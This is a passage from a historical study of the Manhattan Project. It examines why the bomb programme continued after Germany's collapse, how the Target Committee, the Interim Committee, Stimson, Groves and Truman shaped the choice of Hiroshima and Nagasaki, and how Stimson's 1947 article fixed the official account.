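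In September 1944 Roosevelt and Winston Churchill met at Hyde Park, Roosevelt's home in New York, and agreed that when a bomb was ready "it might perhaps, after mature consideration, be used against the Japanese". They did not mention using it on Germany. Yet Groves recalled long afterwards that in December Roosevelt had asked him whether a bomb could be ready for use against Germany. Neither Groves nor Henry Stimson, the secretary of war, mentioned the question in their notes from the time. If Groves remembered correctly, the president did not know what his planners had been assuming for months. In April 1945 Groves wrote to Stimson that the target "is and was always expected to be Japan".

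Many of the scientists had never heard of this expectation. Hans Bethe, who led the theorists at Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the bomb, told Makhijani that he had believed Germany was the first target until it surrendered. Glenn Seaborg, whose team first isolated plutonium, remembered much the same. These memories were fifty years old, but they agree. For perhaps two years, senior officials and many of the scientists worked on the same weapon with different enemies in mind.

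### What the Allies learned about the German programme

The Allies learned only gradually that Germany had no bomb. British intelligence concluded by the end of 1943 that the German work was making no progress. Groves replied in January 1944 that he agreed a German atomic attack was unlikely, but could not treat the matter as closed while reports of German uranium remained unexplained. Stimson told congressional leaders in February that the country was probably in a race with the enemy. By June he was telling them that it had been in a serious race early in the effort.

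Groves had his own source of information on the German bomb program, the Alsos mission, a group of Allied officers and scientists who followed the advancing armies in search of German research. In Italy, according to the Nuclear Museum, two physicists told its members that a German bomb would probably take at least a decade. The most important find came in November 1944 at Strasbourg, where the Germans had put several leading scientists on the university's staff. According to HistoryNet, the captured scientists would not talk, but Samuel Goudsmit, the mission's scientific head, found a large collection of their papers. He concluded that Germany had no atomic bomb and was unlikely to have one in a reasonable time.

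Groves seems not to have fully ruled out a German bomb until the spring of 1945, when the Allies held the German laboratories and the people who had worked in them. His caution was defensible, because a mistake could have been catastrophic. It was also convenient for him, since even a small chance of a German bomb was enough to justify the pace he wanted anyway.

### What each group wanted by early 1945

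Many of the émigré scientists had joined the project mainly to stop Hitler from getting the bomb first. Some now worried about what the United States would do with it. Szilard wanted to raise his concerns with Roosevelt, and Einstein (1945) introduced him to the president in *Letter from Albert Einstein to FDR, 3/25/45*, while admitting that he did not know what Szilard would say.

Groves wanted a working bomb before the war ended. In a note on the project prepared for the new president, Harry Truman, he gave its purpose as winning "the present war more quickly" and saving American lives and treasure (Groves, 1945, *Memorandum by General Leslie R. Groves, to Secretary of War Stimson*). He added that the country would be much safer if it kept its lead in atomic weapons. He may have had the Soviet Union in mind for some time. The Polish physicist Joseph Rotblat remembered him saying over dinner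 in March 1944 that the real purpose of the bomb was to subdue the Soviets, although Rotblat published this four decades later and did not claim to quote him exactly.

Bush and Conant called for full-scale production in 1942, when they feared that Germany was ahead. A year later Bush tried to explain to Roosevelt that the programme's emphasis would shift if they meant to use the bomb on Japan, but he thought he had not got the idea across. He and Conant nevertheless came to support using it there. Stimson was thinking about what would happen after the war. In *Memorandum discussed with the President* (1945), he told Truman on 25 April that the weapon would probably be ready within four months and that the United States was practically certain to lose its monopoly in time.

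James Byrnes, who ran the Office of War Mobilization, worried about what Congress would do if the project produced nothing. Roosevelt's reasons are the hardest to determine. He kept no diary, rarely explained his thinking even to the people he worked with, and died on 12 April 1945.

The end of the German threat removed the main reason that many émigrés had for building the bomb, but Groves and Byrnes had other reasons, which remained. These people could agree on finishing the bomb without agreeing on what it was for.

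### Why Rotblat left and others stayed

Rotblat had come to Los Alamos with the British team. He explained in *Leaving the Bomb Project* that he had wanted to deter Hitler from using an atomic bomb. During 1944 he realised that the war in Europe would be over before the Americans finished theirs. He reasoned that if the Americans needed so long, the Germans were very unlikely to finish first. When he learned towards the end of the year that the Germans had given up their bomb project, he asked to go home. He sailed for Britain on Christmas Eve, and according to IEER he was the only scientist on the project to leave at that time.

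Rotblat's colleagues did not hear why he left the project. Security officers had compiled a dossier accusing him of planning to parachute into Soviet-held Poland with the secrets of the bomb. He showed that much of it was invented, and the chief of intelligence conceded that it was worthless but still forbade him to discuss his reasons for leaving. The official explanation was that he was worried about his wife, whom he had left in Poland.

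Rotblat concluded from conversations before and after he left that the most common reason other scientists stayed was curiosity about whether the calculations would prove right. Some thought the bomb would save American lives by ending the war with Japan, and some agreed that the project ought to stop but feared for their careers. Rotblat thought all of these scientists belonged to a minority who worried about such things, and that most were content to let other people decide how to use their work. This is one man's impression, and he had a stake in the comparison because he had left, but it fits with Richard Feynman wondering decades later why he had kept working without noticing that the original purpose was gone.

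Secrecy is only part of the explanation. Makhijani asks how many scientists would have left in 1943 if they had known about the discussion of Truk. Nobody can answer that, but everyone on the project knew in May 1945 that Germany had surrendered, and very few left. Resigning also meant giving up a place in some of the most exciting physics of the time, and it was unlikely to stop the bomb because the rest of the project would go on.

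### How the project kept going

Historians often say the Manhattan Project had momentum. A programme has momentum when it continues because stopping it would take a decision and continuing does not. The term explains little by itself, but the records show fairly well how the project reached the point where it could continue without a further decision.

The cost rose in stages. In December 1941 Bush put the cost of the early research and pilot plants at four or five million dollars, according to Smyth's *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes*. *We Don't Need Another Manhattan Project* (Wellerstein 2013) says that a year later he guessed the whole effort would cost $400 million. By May 1943 the estimate was roughly $850 million. The Military Policy Committee agreed not to report that figure to higher authority yet because it was so uncertain. Its members expected to look again in August and perhaps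 cut some of the plants. The final bill was about $2 billion, five times the estimate on which Roosevelt had approved the full effort.

Congress might have forced a decision, since it had to supply the money. But Bush told Roosevelt in 1942 that defending the project before an appropriations committee would ruin its secrecy. The first funds therefore came from what the president could spend at his discretion, and later ones from broad army accounts. *Memorandum for the Secretary of War* (Patterson, 1945), which the under secretary of war sent to Stimson in February, describes a closed session with a House subcommittee. Patterson said he needed more money for a most secret project that was important to winning the war. He gave the amount spent so far, declined to answer several other questions, and met no opposition.

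One congressman, Albert Engel, was harder to satisfy. He said he had a duty to ask what public money was for and would demand an investigation unless he learned more. Patterson told Engel and two colleagues that he did not know the nature of the project. He then advised Stimson to give Engel a rough breakdown of spending on land, housing and roads, which Patterson thought would keep Engel quiet for the time being. Much of the argument was about waste, and a congressman who did not know that the project was making a bomb could not ask whether the country still needed one.

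The prospect of a congressional investigation also gave officials a personal reason to finish. Jack Madigan, who worked for the War Department, joked that if the project succeeded there would be no investigation, and if it failed Congress would investigate nothing else. On 3 March 1945 Byrnes warned Roosevelt that a failed project would face "relentless investigation and criticism". Truman had tried to investigate the project himself as a senator in 1944.

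A small calculation shows how such a fear can change a decision. Suppose that finishing a project will cost a further *c*, that it has a chance *p* of working, and that success is worth *V* to the country. A government with only that purpose should continue if *pV* > *c*. Now suppose that the official in charge also expects to suffer blame *B* if the project ends with nothing to show. If he stops, he is certain to be blamed. If he continues, he will be blamed only if it fails. He will therefore continue if

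*p*(*V* + *B*) > *c*.

With *p* = 0.5, *V* = 6 and *c* = 4, the country should stop, because the expected benefit is only 3. If *B* = 4, the left-hand side for the official is 5, so the official carries on. These numbers are invented, and nobody can measure how much Byrnes's worry mattered in 1945. But the money already spent makes *B* larger, which is one way that spending can affect a later choice even when nobody can recover it.

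Few people knew enough to ask whether the project should continue. At its peak it employed about 125,000 people, and Wellerstein writes that most of them did not know what they were making. A person had to know both what the project was for and what Alsos had found to see that the German danger had passed and that this might matter. Nearly everyone who knew both had spent years building the bomb.

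No one ever gave Roosevelt or Truman a list of options that included stopping. Anders (1988), in *The President and the Atomic Bomb*, searched Groves's files to find out who had approved the first test explosion. He found that Roosevelt had approved it by reading a progress report in which Groves called a test "probably" desirable. Groves wrote the report in August 1944, and the work went ahead even though Roosevelt did not see it until 30 December. Truman discussed the project on 25 April 1945, in a meeting of about 45 minutes. He asked about foreign relations and did not seem troubled by the cost. Groves later described Truman's part in the decision as "noninterference", meaning that the president should not upset existing plans.

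Byrnes came closest to getting the project reconsidered when he suggested, in a memorandum of March 1945, that outside scientists review it and that it might continue on a smaller scale. Stimson responded by showing Roosevelt how many eminent physicists were already working on it, and the review did not take place. Even Byrnes was asking only whether the bomb would work, not whether the country still had a use for it now that Germany was beaten.

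### Whether the purpose had really lapsed

Even if all of this is true, momentum may not be why the project continued. The United States was at war with Japan until August 1945. Bush had said in 1942 that the bomb might decide the war, and a weapon that might do so was worth finishing whatever had happened in Germany. On this reading, the project had a second purpose from early on, which remained after the first lapsed.

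The costs support this view, because most of the money went into building plants. Ord notes that construction accounted for 89% of the cost of gaseous diffusion, the main American method of separating the uranium needed for a bomb. By early 1945 the government had paid for most of the construction, so stopping would have saved much less than the project had cost. A government that would never have started a $2 billion programme for use against Japan alone might sensibly have finished one that was nearly complete. The decision to continue can therefore be read as either momentum or ordinary prudence.

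The historian Martin Sherwin combined the two readings. According to Walker's *The Decision to Use the Bomb*, Sherwin found that senior officials mainly wanted to end the war quickly, but never seriously questioned the assumption, which Truman inherited, that they would use the bomb.

The project's continuation is poor evidence for either reading, since both predict it. Better evidence would be a paper from the winter of 1944–45 comparing finishing the bomb with slowing down or stopping, and counting only the costs still to come and the likely gain against Japan. The reports to the presidents that Anders traced were about progress and dates. When the Military Policy Committee considered cutting plants in 1943, its doubts were about cost and technical need. The lack of such a comparison supports the momentum reading, but not decisively, because officials in the middle of a war may not write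 down an answer that seems obvious to all of them.

The pace of the work is also strong evidence that insurance was not the only motive, since the hurry should have eased once Germany was out of the race. Instead, IEER describes the work as speeding up after the Alsos finding, and Rotblat, in Physics Today's *The Early Days of Pugwash*, recalled that its tempo did not slacken even after Hitler's defeat. The pace does not separate the other explanations, because an official who wanted to save soldiers' lives and one who dreaded an inquiry would both have wanted a bomb before Japan surrendered. Their reasons to hurry would have differed only if Japan had seemed sure to surrender before a bomb was ready. The first official would then have had little reason to rush, while the second would have had more reason than ever.

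German officials considered a full-scale bomb programme in 1942 and decided against it. Continuing at that point required an enormous new commitment, so someone had to approve it. Roosevelt faced a similar choice the same year and approved the American programme. The Americans reached no comparable decision point after that, which suggests that the timing of a decision can matter as much as the reasons available when it is made.

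After Japan surrendered, according to Wellerstein, the project's expensive plants declined and the American nuclear programme languished until the late 1940s. He attributes this partly to the lack of a coherent policy on atomic energy. Even so, the decline is some evidence that the programme had not run on momentum alone, since momentum should have sustained it better after the war ended.

A single well-informed decision-maker would probably also have chosen to finish the bomb in early 1945, so the project's survival is weak evidence against treating the government as one actor. Momentum probably had more influence on the assumption that a finished bomb would be used. In 1939 the aim had been to deter Hitler, which did not require dropping a bomb. Nobody in authority seems to have made a deliberate decision to change that aim. By the spring of 1945, when officials formed committees to discuss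 targets, they were mostly considering where and how to use the bomb.

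## How the targets were chosen and the bombs dropped

In the spring of 1945, officials took it for granted that the United States would use the bomb, but they still had to choose the cities, the aiming point in each, the date and the number of bombs, and decide whether to warn the Japanese. Malloy (2009), in *Four Days in May*, found that American leaders discussed such questions at length and sometimes heatedly. Between April and August, different people made these decisions, often without knowing what the others had in mind, and Truman made very few of them.

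### The Target Committee

The idea of bombing a city seems to have come from the bomb's designers. Malloy (2007), in *The Rules of Civilized Warfare*, traces it to Los Alamos in 1943 and 1944, where engineers were working on a weapon that would do most of its damage by blast, which is most destructive among light buildings. By December 1944 William Parsons, who ran the ordnance work, was asking only which Japanese city to destroy first, and he expected the answer to depend on the strength of the buildings and the contour of the ground.

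Historians have often argued that cities were chosen as targets because the firebombing of Japan had already accustomed Americans to killing civilians. They point above all to the raid of March 1945, which killed as many as 100,000 people in Tokyo. Malloy points out that the assumption that atomic bombs would be used on cities was older than the raid, though he thinks the raid made it easier for officials in Washington to accept.

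In April a Target Committee of air force officers and Los Alamos scientists began to meet. Groves and his aide, General Thomas Farrell, headed it, according to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*. Atomic Archive's *Summary of Target Committee Meetings* (1945) contains the minutes of the second meeting, held on 10 and 11 May in the office of J. Robert Oppenheimer, the director of Los Alamos. The members wanted important targets in urban areas more than three miles across, which a blast could damage effectively and which the air force was unlikely to have attacked by August. The last condition mattered because, as OSTI notes, the air force planned to eliminate every major Japanese city by the start of 1946. It was willing to set five targets aside.

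| Target | Rating | What the committee saw in it |
|---|---|---|
| Kyoto | AA | A million people, industries moving in, and an educated population likely to grasp what the weapon meant |
| Hiroshima | AA | An army depot and port inside an industrial city, with hills that might focus the blast |
| Yokohama | A | Undamaged industry, but the heaviest anti-aircraft defences in Japan |
| Kokura Arsenal | A | One of the country's largest arsenals, with a city around it |
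| Niigata | B | A port that was becoming more important as others suffered damage |

The committee recommended the first four. It did not want a small military target on its own, in case the crew missed and wasted the bomb. It also wanted the first attack to be spectacular enough for other countries to recognise the weapon's importance. That was a diplomatic aim, and nobody seems to have asked the committee, a group of airmen and physicists, to pursue it.

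The committee members had only a rough idea of how powerful the plutonium bomb would be. They set its fuse on the assumption that it would explode with the force of about 2,000 tons of TNT, and their highest estimate was 5,000 tons. The one that exploded over Nagasaki was equal to about 21,000 tons. The members also discussed bombing the emperor's palace but agreed that any such proposal should come from "authorities on military policy", a condition they did not set for Kyoto.

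Officials were in a hurry, and the weather gave them a good reason to approve several cities and let airmen choose among them on the day. They wanted the crew to see the target because they did not trust radar to be accurate enough. With three cities to choose from, they put the chance of waiting more than two weeks for a good forecast at only 2%. If the cities were equally cloudy and their weather were independent, a mission with a single target would have had about a 27% chance of such a delay, since 0.27 cubed is about 0.02. Japanese cities share some of their weather, so the real advantage of a list was probably smaller.

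Only the offices of Groves, Oppenheimer and Parsons received copies of these minutes. At a third meeting, on 28 May, the committee reduced the list to Kyoto, Hiroshima and Niigata. The members agreed to leave the choice of aiming points to the airmen's base. They also agreed to ignore the industrial areas, which were small and lay on the edges of the cities, and to drop the first bomb on the city centre.

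### A war plant and its workers' houses

Stimson and General George Marshall, the Army's chief of staff, discussed targets on 29 May without knowing what their subordinates had agreed the day before. The two men wanted something close to the opposite. Marshall suggested starting with a purely military target, such as a large naval installation. If that brought no result, the Americans could name several manufacturing areas, warn the people there to leave, and then destroy them. Stimson had told Truman two weeks earlier that the rules for sparing civilians should apply to new weapons as far as possible.

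Secrecy had already hampered another discussion that day. Joseph Grew, the acting secretary of state, wanted to assure the Japanese that they could keep their emperor. Stimson was sympathetic but advised waiting. In his diary he called it "an awkward meeting" because he could not mention the bomb in front of some of those present. As a result, officials made important choices about how to use the bomb before they had agreed what kind of surrender they would accept.

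The Interim Committee met in Stimson's office on 31 May. Truman had approved the civilian committee early that month to advise on the future of atomic energy, and nobody had asked it to choose targets. Stimson presided, Byrnes represented the president, and Bush and Conant were members. Oppenheimer and three other physicists attended as a scientific panel. The committee spent most of the morning on postwar questions, including what to tell the Soviet Union. Over lunch some of those present discussed demonstrating the bomb to the Japanese without killing anyone, but Oppenheimer and Groves thought that only an attack on real buildings would be enough. Marshall had other business and missed the afternoon discussion of targets.

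Stimson said that they could not concentrate on a civilian area but should make a profound impression on as many of the inhabitants as possible. Conant then proposed targeting a vital war plant with a large workforce, "closely surrounded by workers' houses", and Stimson agreed. The next day the committee recommended attacking such a target as soon as possible and without warning. It left the final choice of target to the military.

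Almost anyone present could accept that wording. Stimson could take it to mean a factory, and an officer who knew the Target Committee's plans could take it to mean a city. The members of the Interim Committee may have agreed on a sentence while having different actions in mind, unlike the ministers in the earlier radar station example, who agreed on one action for different reasons.

Groves could have cleared this up, since his own committee had just decided to ignore factories and aim at city centres. Malloy concludes that Groves apparently didn't mention the decision, then or later. But Stimson had sent for the Target Committee's report only the day before, during a quarrel over Kyoto, so he had at least a chance to find out. Malloy thinks Stimson was partly deceiving himself. By then, Los Alamos had also nearly finished a bomb poorly suited to the purely military targets Stimson and Marshall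 preferred.

Nobody on the committee was an expert on Japan. Oppenheimer later said, "We didn't know beans about the military situation in Japan." The members do not seem to have discussed how killing workers and their families would make the Japanese government surrender.

Stimson reported the recommendations to Truman on 6 June. He said he wanted to hold the air force to precision bombing, partly so that the United States would not get a reputation for "outdoing Hitler in atrocities". He added that he was a little afraid the air force would leave Japan so bombed out that the new weapon would have no "fair background to show its strength". Truman laughed and said he understood.

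Marshall tried once more to influence the choice of target on 13 June, when Groves showed him a list that included Kokura Arsenal, Hiroshima and Niigata. Marshall preferred Kokura, probably because the arsenal was the closest thing to a military target on the list. Groves had given different reasons in his descriptions.

### The objections of June

Some of the project's own scientists argued against a surprise attack. On 11 June a committee at the Chicago laboratory, led by the physicist James Franck, sent Stimson's office a report that Szilard also signed. The Franck Report was mostly about the world after the war. It argued that if the United States dropped the bomb on Japan without warning, other countries would be less likely to trust American proposals for international control of atomic weapons, and an arms race would follow. It suggested demonstrating the bomb in a desert or on a barren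 island, in front of representatives of the United Nations.

Stimson's aides passed the question to Oppenheimer's panel. On 16 June the panel answered that it could propose no technical demonstration likely to end the war and saw no acceptable alternative to direct military use. Oppenheimer, who wrote the reply, conceded that scientists disagreed and that he and his colleagues had no special competence in political and military problems. Malloy describes the panel itself as badly divided. The answer was reasonable as a judgment of whether a demonstration would make Japan surrender, although the panel knew little about Japan. It did not really address Franck's argument about the arms race.

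Teaching American History's *Minutes of Meetings Held at the White House on Monday June 18* (1945) shows that on 21 June the Interim Committee still wanted to use the bomb at the earliest opportunity, without warning, on a "dual target", the members' new name for Conant's factory and its surroundings. Six days later Ralph Bard, the under secretary of the navy and a member of the committee, dissented in a memorandum that did not change the recommendation. He wanted to give Japan two or three days' warning, and he thought the Japanese might be looking for an excuse to surrender.

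The political scientist Leon Sigal explained this in a 1978 article by arguing that officials used the committees on the bomb to settle questions in advance. The events of June fit his account fairly well. Franck's group wrote after the Interim Committee had already recommended an attack without warning, and the men who judged the group's proposal had been present when the committee made that recommendation. Bard was dissenting from a recommendation he had helped make. An official who wanted to reopen the matter now had to explain why a committee of eminent people had been wrong.

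Not all of this was a manoeuvre, though. A committee can close off a question even if nobody set it up to do so, and the Interim Committee seems to have come to the subject of targets through a conversation over lunch.

### The dispute over Kyoto

The quarrel over Kyoto began on 30 May, the day before the Interim Committee discussed targets. Stimson summoned Groves and asked for the Target Committee's report. Groves said he would rather discuss it with Marshall first. By Groves's account, Stimson told him, "On this matter I am the kingpin", and made him send for the report.

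Stimson had visited Kyoto in the 1920s. According to the Nuclear Museum, Groves remembered him saying at once, "I don't want Kyoto bombed", and then describing its history as the ancient capital and a centre of Japanese culture. Stimson also considered how people would regard the United States after the war. That day Groves asked the air force to tell its chief that Stimson and Marshall "did not approve the three targets we had selected, particularly Kyoto".

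Malloy infers from these words that they had objected to other targets besides Kyoto, which seems right. But Hiroshima and Niigata were back on the list two weeks later, and Stimson does not seem to have fought to spare either city as he did Kyoto.

Groves kept pressing for Kyoto. It was the largest of his targets and the hardest to replace, because the committee thought its educated inhabitants would best appreciate the bomb's significance. In July Stimson went to the Potsdam Conference, where Truman was meeting Churchill and Stalin outside Berlin. On 21 July one of Stimson's aides cabled him, at Groves's request, to ask whether Kyoto, Stimson's "pet city", could be the first choice after all. Stimson refused, and this time he took the matter to Truman. He wrote in his diary on 24 July that he had warned the president that bitterness over the bombing of Kyoto might turn the Japanese towards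 the Russians after the war. Truman agreed emphatically. Groves then added Nagasaki to the list.

Groves had most of the information in this dispute and was very persistent, but Stimson was his superior and cared enough to keep saying no. The outcome is hard to predict from the offices the two men held, since both worked for the War Department. Allison's "baggage", the experience and feelings that officials bring to a job, explains it better. If the secretary of war had been someone who had never visited Kyoto, the first atomic bomb would quite possibly have fallen there.

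### What Truman thought he had approved

On 25 July Truman wrote in his diary that he had told Stimson to use the bomb against "military objectives and soldiers and sailors", not women and children, and that the target would be "a purely military one".

Hiroshima had a large army depot and many soldiers, but the bomb exploded over the middle of the city. By the estimate Malloy uses, it immediately killed about 80,000 people, the great majority of them civilians. The main war plants, on the outskirts, were largely undamaged.

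In *What You May Not Know About Truman*, which summarises the case made in his 2025 book *The Most Awful Responsibility*, the historian Alex Wellerstein argues that Truman's diary entry was sincere but mistaken. He thinks Truman made one real decision about the bomb before Hiroshima, which was to back Stimson in sparing Kyoto, and that Truman misunderstood it as a choice between a city and a military base. In Wellerstein's view, Truman did not learn that Hiroshima was a city until 8 August. According to *Eric Ross on Alex Wellerstein's The Most Awful Responsibility*, the book partly blames Stimson, who was so determined to save Kyoto that he exaggerated the contrast between the two places.

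Wellerstein told Thomas (2026), in *Q&A*, that he reached this conclusion by going through every documented contact between Truman and the people planning the attacks. He tried not to assume that Truman had other briefings just because a president should have had them. Publishers Weekly's *The Most Awful Responsibility* includes two of his findings. Stimson's notes on his meetings with Truman never indicate that he told Truman civilians would die, and a sample announcement that Truman received named "Nagasaki Naval Base" as the target.

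Other writers judge Truman more harshly. Mitchell (2013), in *Countdown to Hiroshima for August 1*, says that the president and the officials who drafted his announcement knew it was false to call Hiroshima a military base. According to Patheos' *President Harry Truman and Others Reveal Moral Qualms and Quandaries*, Barton Bernstein and Richard Frank have argued that Truman either did not understand the bomb's power or deceived himself about the targets. Malloy also thinks Truman deceived himself, but notes that the target reports sent to Potsdam emphasized the cities' military industries. He adds that nobody seems to have told Truman the airmen would aim to do as much damage as possible to the whole city.

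The diary doesn't show whether Truman was mistaken or fooling himself, because he would have written the same entry either way. It is better evidence against Mitchell's view, since Truman had little reason to lie in his own diary. His public statements are weaker evidence of what he believed. In a broadcast on 9 August, he told the country that the first bomb had fallen on "Hiroshima, a military base". An official in the Office of War Information argued in a memorandum circulated the same day that describing the targets as military was "peculiarly necessary" because of the "moral vulnerability" involved. The broadcast also poses a problem for Wellerstein's account, in which Truman had learned the day before that Hiroshima was a city. The phrase "a military base" may have survived from an earlier draft, or Truman may by then have been defending what he had done.

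The meeting of 6 June is a more serious difficulty for Wellerstein's account. Stimson had come to report the Interim Committee's recommendations, which called for a target where women and children would be living, a factory surrounded by workers' houses. Truman may not have taken this in, or he may have thought seven weeks later that the decision on Kyoto had changed the plan. Wellerstein's account depends on one of these explanations or a similar one. He calls it an interpretation and does not expect it to be the last word, which seems the right degree of confidence.

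He has also changed his mind. In his 2013 account of Walker's work, he wrote that there was no evidence Truman had worried about the ethics of the bomb before Hiroshima, and that even asking what Truman thought was the wrong question.

### The order to General Spaatz

Groves drafted the order to General Carl Spaatz, who was about to take command of the strategic bombers in the Pacific, and sent the draft to Potsdam on 24 July. Marshall replied the next day with a one-line telegram saying that Stimson approved. General Thomas Handy, standing in for Marshall in Washington, issued the order to Spaatz that same day.

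Handy told Spaatz to drop the first bomb on Hiroshima, Kokura, Niigata or Nagasaki as soon after about 3 August as the weather allowed visual bombing. Spaatz was to drop further bombs on the same targets "as soon as made ready by the project staff". Handy set no limit on their number and did not ask Spaatz to check with anyone between attacks. He had delegated the date of each attack and the choice of city, which after 25 July depended on forecasters, airmen and the technicians assembling the bombs.

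Truman never signed this order or any other for the use of the bomb against Japan. In the order, Handy cited the approval of Stimson and Marshall, and mentioned the president only in a paragraph reserving the release of any news to Truman and Stimson. Malloy thinks Truman's advisers almost certainly discussed the order with him. Wellerstein told Thomas that he had seen no contemporary evidence that Truman even saw it, and that Stimson and Marshall would not necessarily have thought he needed to. *The Burden of the Bomb*, a review of Wellerstein's book in The Cipher Brief, calls Truman's assent to the target list "deciding without actually choosing".

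Britain also had to consent, under an agreement Roosevelt and Churchill made in 1943. Hymans (2023), in *Britain and Hiroshima*, found that senior British officials worried about the strategic consequences of a sudden attack. During 1944 they tried to raise the bomb's wartime use and postwar control with Washington, but Churchill rebuffed them. Hymans considers it misleading to explain British consent as the choice of a single rational state, as historians usually have.

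### From Hiroshima to Nagasaki

The planners on Tinian, the Pacific island from which the bombers flew, soon dropped Niigata because they thought its layout would not show off the blast well enough. Then on 31 July Spaatz sent Washington two urgent messages asking for guidance, because intelligence reports placed camps for Allied prisoners of war in every city on the list except Hiroshima. Officials debated whether to ask Stimson. Groves sent the reply himself, telling Spaatz that the targets were unchanged but that he could put Hiroshima first. In fact, the Japanese were holding about a dozen American airmen in Hiroshima.

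Hiroshima was by now the only city that had been on every version of the list. Stimson had opposed bombing Kyoto and Marshall had spoken in favor of bombing Kokura, but nobody with influence had argued specifically for or against Hiroshima.

The airmen also chose where to aim. The bombardier and navigator of the *Enola Gay*, the aircraft that carried the first bomb, picked a T-shaped bridge in the centre of Hiroshima because they could recognise it from 30,000 feet. Their commander, Paul Tibbets, insisted decades later that he had not needed to clear aiming points with anyone. When Stimson accepted the compromise on 31 May, he thought the Americans would be attacking a factory. Aiming at the city centre left very little of that compromise.

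The *Enola Gay* dropped its bomb on 6 August, and work on the next one continued without a break. Spaatz's commanders had planned to use it on the 11th but brought the attack forward two days because forecasters expected bad weather. On the 9th the pilot Charles Sweeney set out for Kokura, where the aiming point was inside the arsenal. Smoke and cloud hid it, so he went on to Nagasaki.

Nagasaki was under cloud too, and Sweeney was running short of fuel. The Target Committee had wanted crews to bring the bomb back if they could not see the target, unless the aircraft was in no condition to land safely. Sweeney and Frederick Ashworth, the naval officer in charge of the bomb, agreed to drop it by radar if they had to. At the last moment the bombardier saw a gap in the cloud and chose a new aiming point.

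The planned aiming point in Nagasaki was in a residential district downtown. Because of cloud, the bomb fell several miles to the north, between two large war plants, which made this the attack that came closest to Conant's formula. The hills sheltered much of the city, and although the bomb was more powerful than the one dropped on Hiroshima, it killed about half as many people at once, roughly 35,000.

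Truman did not choose the three-day interval between the two bombings. He made no new decision between 6 and 9 August, and Wellerstein thinks he did not know that a second bomb would be ready so soon. Someone trying to infer American intentions from the bombings would probably start with the interval, and could mistake it for a message, perhaps that Japan had been given a short time to surrender and had let it run out.

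### The halt of 10 August

On 8 August Stimson showed Truman photographs of Hiroshima, and Truman spoke of the "terrible responsibility" that such destruction placed on him. On 10 August Groves told Marshall in a memo that another bomb could be ready for use as early as the 17th. Marshall wrote on the memo, "It is not to be released over Japan without express authority from the President."

Henry Wallace, the secretary of commerce, recorded Truman's explanation to the cabinet that day. Truman said that the thought of wiping out another 100,000 people was too horrible, and that he did not like killing "all those kids". News had just arrived that Japan was offering to surrender if it could keep its emperor. That offer would have given any government enough reason to wait, so the halt alone is weak evidence that Truman was horrified. His words to the cabinet are stronger evidence, as is a letter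 of 9 August in which he wrote of his "humane feeling for the women and children in Japan". Wellerstein calls the halt Truman's first truly informed major decision about the bomb, and thinks he also feared that he had lost control of it.

Spaatz and his commanders were discussing targets for a third bomb that same day. Spaatz wrote in his diary on the 11th that he had never favoured destroying whole cities with everyone in them, but he had carried out the order and was preparing to do so again. His doubts did not change the attacks, while the president's instruction took effect at once.

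This supports Krasner's argument that a president can control his government when he is paying attention to it, but the conditions here made control easy. Truman was stopping one kind of attack, the next bomb was a week away, and only a few people needed to receive the instruction. It would have been harder for a president to change how the air force bombed cities in general. Stimson, the secretary of war, had been asking for precision bombing since before the first atomic test, without much success.

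Truman had the same authority on 8 August as on the 10th. If Wellerstein is right, Truman did not use it in time to save Nagasaki because he did not know there was anything to stop. If Malloy is right, Truman knew enough in July to have asked more questions, but did not ask them because he wanted the bomb soon, for the war and for his dealings with Stalin. On Wellerstein's account, Truman was a poor guide to what his government was about to do, because its plans differed from what he thought they were. On Malloy's, he was a fairly good guide to whether the United States would use the bomb, but an analyst would still have had to ask the airmen on Tinian where it would fall.

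## What historians conclude about American motives and Japan's surrender

Two weeks after Hiroshima, 85% of Americans told Gallup they approved of the bombing, according to The New Atlantis' *Why Were They Dropped?*. The historian Richard Frank, in FPRI's *Ending the Pacific War* (2009), says that no significant controversy followed for about two decades. But the Federal Council of Churches called the bombing "morally indefensible", according to American Heritage's *Did We Really Need to Drop the Bomb?*. Officials worried enough about such critics to publish a reply, which became the standard account of why the United States had dropped the bomb.

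### How officials settled on one reason

In August 1946 the *New Yorker* devoted an issue to John Hersey's "Hiroshima", which followed six survivors. Norman Cousins, the editor of the *Saturday Review*, then asked whether Americans felt any responsibility for what he called a crime. Conant, who had proposed bombing a war plant surrounded by workers' houses, was alarmed. According to Mother Jones' *A Magazine Story Opened Eyes to Hiroshima's Horror*, he wrote to Harvey Bundy, Stimson's former assistant, that someone of great authority should publish a "statement of fact", and listed the points to include.

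Stimson agreed to put his name to the article. Harvey Bundy's son McGeorge did much of the writing, after collecting drafts from his father, Groves and two others. Harvey Bundy's draft gave saving lives as the main aim, while Groves described careful men making a wise decision. Conant then added a passage arguing against a demonstration of the bomb and asked for cuts. The History News Network essay says that the Truman administration commissioned the article. Mother Jones describes the White House as less directly involved, though Truman had separately urged Stimson to set the record straight. Stimson told a friend that he had rarely doubted a paper so much at the last minute.

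In February 1947, *Harper's* published *The Decision to Use the Atomic Bomb*, in which Stimson (1947) wrote that his "chief purpose" had been to win the war with as few American soldiers killed as possible. He had been told that invading Japan might cause over a million American casualties. He called the bomb the "least abhorrent choice" and the "controlling factor" in Japan's decision to surrender.

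Stimson left out a good deal. Sherwin (1995), in *Hiroshima as Politics and History*, points out that Stimson had often written in his diary about the bomb's value in dealing with Stalin but did not mention this to his readers. Sherwin also says that Stimson failed to discuss intercepted messages showing that the Japanese were trying to surrender on conditions. That criticism needs some qualification, because Stimson did mention Japan's approaches to Moscow, though he dismissed them as vague and said that Japan had wanted to keep important conquests. He never told his readers that the Soviet Union had entered the war two days before Japan offered to surrender.

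Conant had wanted to cut any mention of officials' discussions about letting Japan keep its emperor, but he seems to have only partly succeeded. Stimson published his 2 July 1945 advice to Truman that allowing a constitutional monarchy would make Japan substantially more likely to accept the Allied terms. He also noted that the Allies' 26 July ultimatum from Potsdam did not mention the emperor, but he did not explain why.

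Most of the press accepted the article as a plain record. Time's *Least Abhorrent Choice* said Stimson had made the record "explicit and complete", and the *New York Times* found his reasoning irrefutable. A decade later, an official historian called the article the first authoritative explanation of the decision (U.S. Army, 1957). In the 1990s, when the Smithsonian was preparing an exhibition around the *Enola Gay*, the American Legion insisted on removing a sentence saying people still disputed whether the bomb had been necessary to end the war quickly. The Smithsonian cancelled the historical exhibits in January 1995.

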